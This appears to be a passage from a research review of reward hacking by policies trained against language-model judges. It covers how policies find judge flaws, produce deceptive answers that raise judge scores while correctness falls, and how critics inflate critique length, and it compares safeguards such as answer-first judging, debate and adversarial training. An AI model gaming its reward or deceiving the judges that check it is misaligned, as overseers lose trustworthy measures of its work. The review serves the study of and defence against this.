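A judge's accuracy is an average over a fixed set of answers, but training can move the policy towards answers that the judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge seriously misjudges one kind of answer, which makes up one in a thousand test answers. This lowers its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if the judge gives such answers the top score, each training step makes them more common, until they are most of what the policy writes.

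*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested this explanation on judges that check mathematics answers against a reference. For each known flaw in a judge, the paper multiplied the chance that the policy would produce an answer exploiting the flaw by the chance that the judge would accept it. With 256 answers per step, if 4% of answers exploit a flaw and the judge accepts 60% of those, the policy earns about six rewards per step from it. If the judge accepts every such answer but only 0.1% of answers exploit the flaw, the policy earns about one reward every four steps.

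In the 12 runs of their main experiments where a policy exploited the judge, the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest product. The researchers also measured how well different numbers separated exploited flaws from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The product scored 0.974. The judge's accuracy scored 0.379, worse than chance, because policies tended to exploit the more accurate judges.

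Exploitation happened only on hard problems, because GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when the judge rejects most of the others in its group. If the judge accepts one bad answer in a group of eight and rejects the other seven, the bad answer's advantage is 2.65. If the judge accepts six of the eight, the same answer's advantage is 0.58. These runs were artificial in that Lyu and colleagues had put the flawed answers into the policy's earlier training data. Without that step, the policies did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps.

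The quality of a judge's reasons may also matter. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy separately with two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. The rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On HelpSteer3, the judges' reasons did not match the reference reasons in 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59.0% of RRM-32B's. If a judge picks the right answer because of its formatting, a policy can learn to supply only the formatting. This is a plausible explanation for the collapse, but the two judges may differ in many other ways.

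*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 tended to improve policies less. Accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted policy improvement much better.

### Better rewards, or the same weaknesses?

One explanation for Liu and colleagues' results is that reasoning judges are better rewards because they catch more mistakes, and that the deception appeared only because training went on for so long. Another is that the distilled judges imitated the gold-standard judge so closely that they shared its weaknesses. On that view, the policies hacked both kinds of judge, but the gold-standard judge detected the exploits that worked on non-reasoning judges and missed those that worked on judges trained to reason as it did.

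Weaknesses shared between the judges explain the evidence better than reasoning itself does. Reasoning judges trained without the gold-standard judge's traces did not lead to better policies, and the policies with the highest scores were the ones that had learned to deceive.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, seem at first to contradict Liu and colleagues. They trained Qwen3 judges with up to 14 billion parameters to compare short stories, then used the judges' verdicts on newly written pairs to train policies with DPO. The reasoning judges were more accurate than the non-reasoning ones at every size. But in seven of eight settings, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak score from the gold-standard judge. Its average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons.

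Raychev and colleagues' gold-standard judge, however, was a non-reasoning model. In both studies, the more successful judges were of the same type as the gold-standard judge, reasoning or non-reasoning. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were also trained by reinforcement learning alone, without traces to imitate, and judges trained that way led to poor policies in Liu and colleagues' experiments too. Raychev and colleagues mention shared preferences between the non-reasoning judges as a possible explanation, but they did not test it.

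A different model, Qwen3-235B, compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It preferred the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge in 42 of them, which is no clear difference. A high gold-standard score did not guarantee varied writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge began with the same line.

A judge's accuracy did not reliably predict the quality of the policy trained against it, even between versions of the same judge. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge led to a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training, when it was 82.3% accurate.

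Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because the deceptive outputs also worked on GPT-4.1, whose traces were not used to train the judges. Some weaknesses seem to be common to many language models. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) also found shared weaknesses when models judged answers to school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B judged its own answers and was then trained on the verdicts. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. The model had to answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families accepted many of the same wrong answers. A panel of judges from three families accepted 55% of them, even though acceptance required a unanimous vote.

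### Separating real gains from apparent ones

On tasks with checkable answers, researchers can compare the judge's reward with the truth. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics in 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on one answer at a time, without reasoning first. In one combination, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. Average accuracy rose by no more than 4 points in any combination. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so it could improve.

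Better judges were harder to fool, but late in training even the strongest accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the others accepted 76% to 99%. In some combinations, accuracy stayed flat. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as requiring a fall in the true reward, so these cases are reward hacking but not over-optimisation.

How much of the rise in reward reflects real improvement can vary greatly between judges. *SeekJudge* (2026) compares judges for training agents that operate a computer, using a program to check whether each task is done. With one judge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to the judge but only 5.1 according to the program. With the paper's own judge, the gains were 13.7 and 9.5 points.

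Training with a pairwise judge can also bring real gains. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, it raised scores by 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and by 5.8 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Both have checkable answers, so deceiving a judge can't explain the gains. The developers used the policy from step 20 to limit drift, although the judge rated another version higher. Liu and colleagues' policies needed at least 700 steps before their scores rose sharply. The contrast suggests that a short run can improve a policy before it learns to deceive the judge, though steps in the two projects are not equivalent.

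For open-ended writing, the equivalent check is to have people read the policy's answers, but few studies do this. In the human evaluation of *Writing-Zero*, most comparisons were ties. Liu and colleagues inspected outputs themselves but don't report independent human ratings, and Raychev and colleagues used only model judges.

*PROBE* (2026) trains a model to provoke tool-using agents into breaking their rules, with a judge supplying part of the reward. For one rule, the violations the judge reported rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a fixed check confirmed none of them. Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases across this rule and three others. They agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the judge agreed with them only about as often as chance would predict.

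### Which safeguards have worked?

Larger judges, rubrics, warnings in the prompt and penalties for drifting did not stop the hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Training against a panel of judges can make it worse. When Zhou trained a policy to satisfy three judges at once, a fourth judge not used in training went from accepting 56% of the policy's wrong answers to 85%.

Fixing known flaws one at a time may not be enough either. In each of four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw with a rule, and the policy exploited another. However, their calculation before training correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit in three of the four runs, so developers could use it to decide what to fix first.

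Zhou found that, on questions with a definite answer, a judge accepts far fewer wrong answers if it writes down its own answer before using the one it is judging. Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution, and 1.2% when it had to commit to an answer first. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only a match. When Zhou used this version as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem, and on programming tasks, committing first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge less reliable. The method also doesn't work for essays, which have no single answer to match.

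A critic may be easier to extend to open-ended tasks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The policy wrote a solution, then argued as a critic that the solution was wrong. The judge read both and voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the policy received a reward of 0.75 for the solution and 0.25 for the critique.

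Without the critic, the policy soon learned to fool the judge, and the policy's accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when training rewarded correct answers directly, so debate with the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Sustained accuracy matters more in practice than the higher peak, because developers without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. Some of that sustained accuracy may reflect slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch for writing solutions.

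The critic can also hack the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though the limit also leaves less room for valid but complicated objections. They tested only mathematics.

Developers can also make the judge harder to exploit. *R-Align* rewards the judge only if its verdict is right and its reasons match a reference. For a 14-billion-parameter judge, this lowered the share of correct verdicts whose reasons didn't match from 40.0% to 29.2% on HelpSteer3, while rewarding the verdict alone raised it to 46.9%. Policies trained with the resulting judges did better on science, coding, instruction following and general tasks. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked the match in the tests, so part of the improvement in reasons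 is closer agreement with that one model.

Another approach is to train reward models on inputs designed to fool them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with these reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and that a model judge preferred them. This held even for a reward model that had become worse on ordinary held-out data, another case in which a fixed test was misleading. But the judge, again a language model, could share weaknesses with the reward model.

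A judge can also learn during the policy's training. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the judge learns to distinguish the policy's answers from a set of reference answers, and the policy earns more reward the more its answers resemble the references. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA updated the judge more simply, by revising its principles between rounds. Updating adapts the judge to what the policy currently writes, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the judge and the policy can settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.
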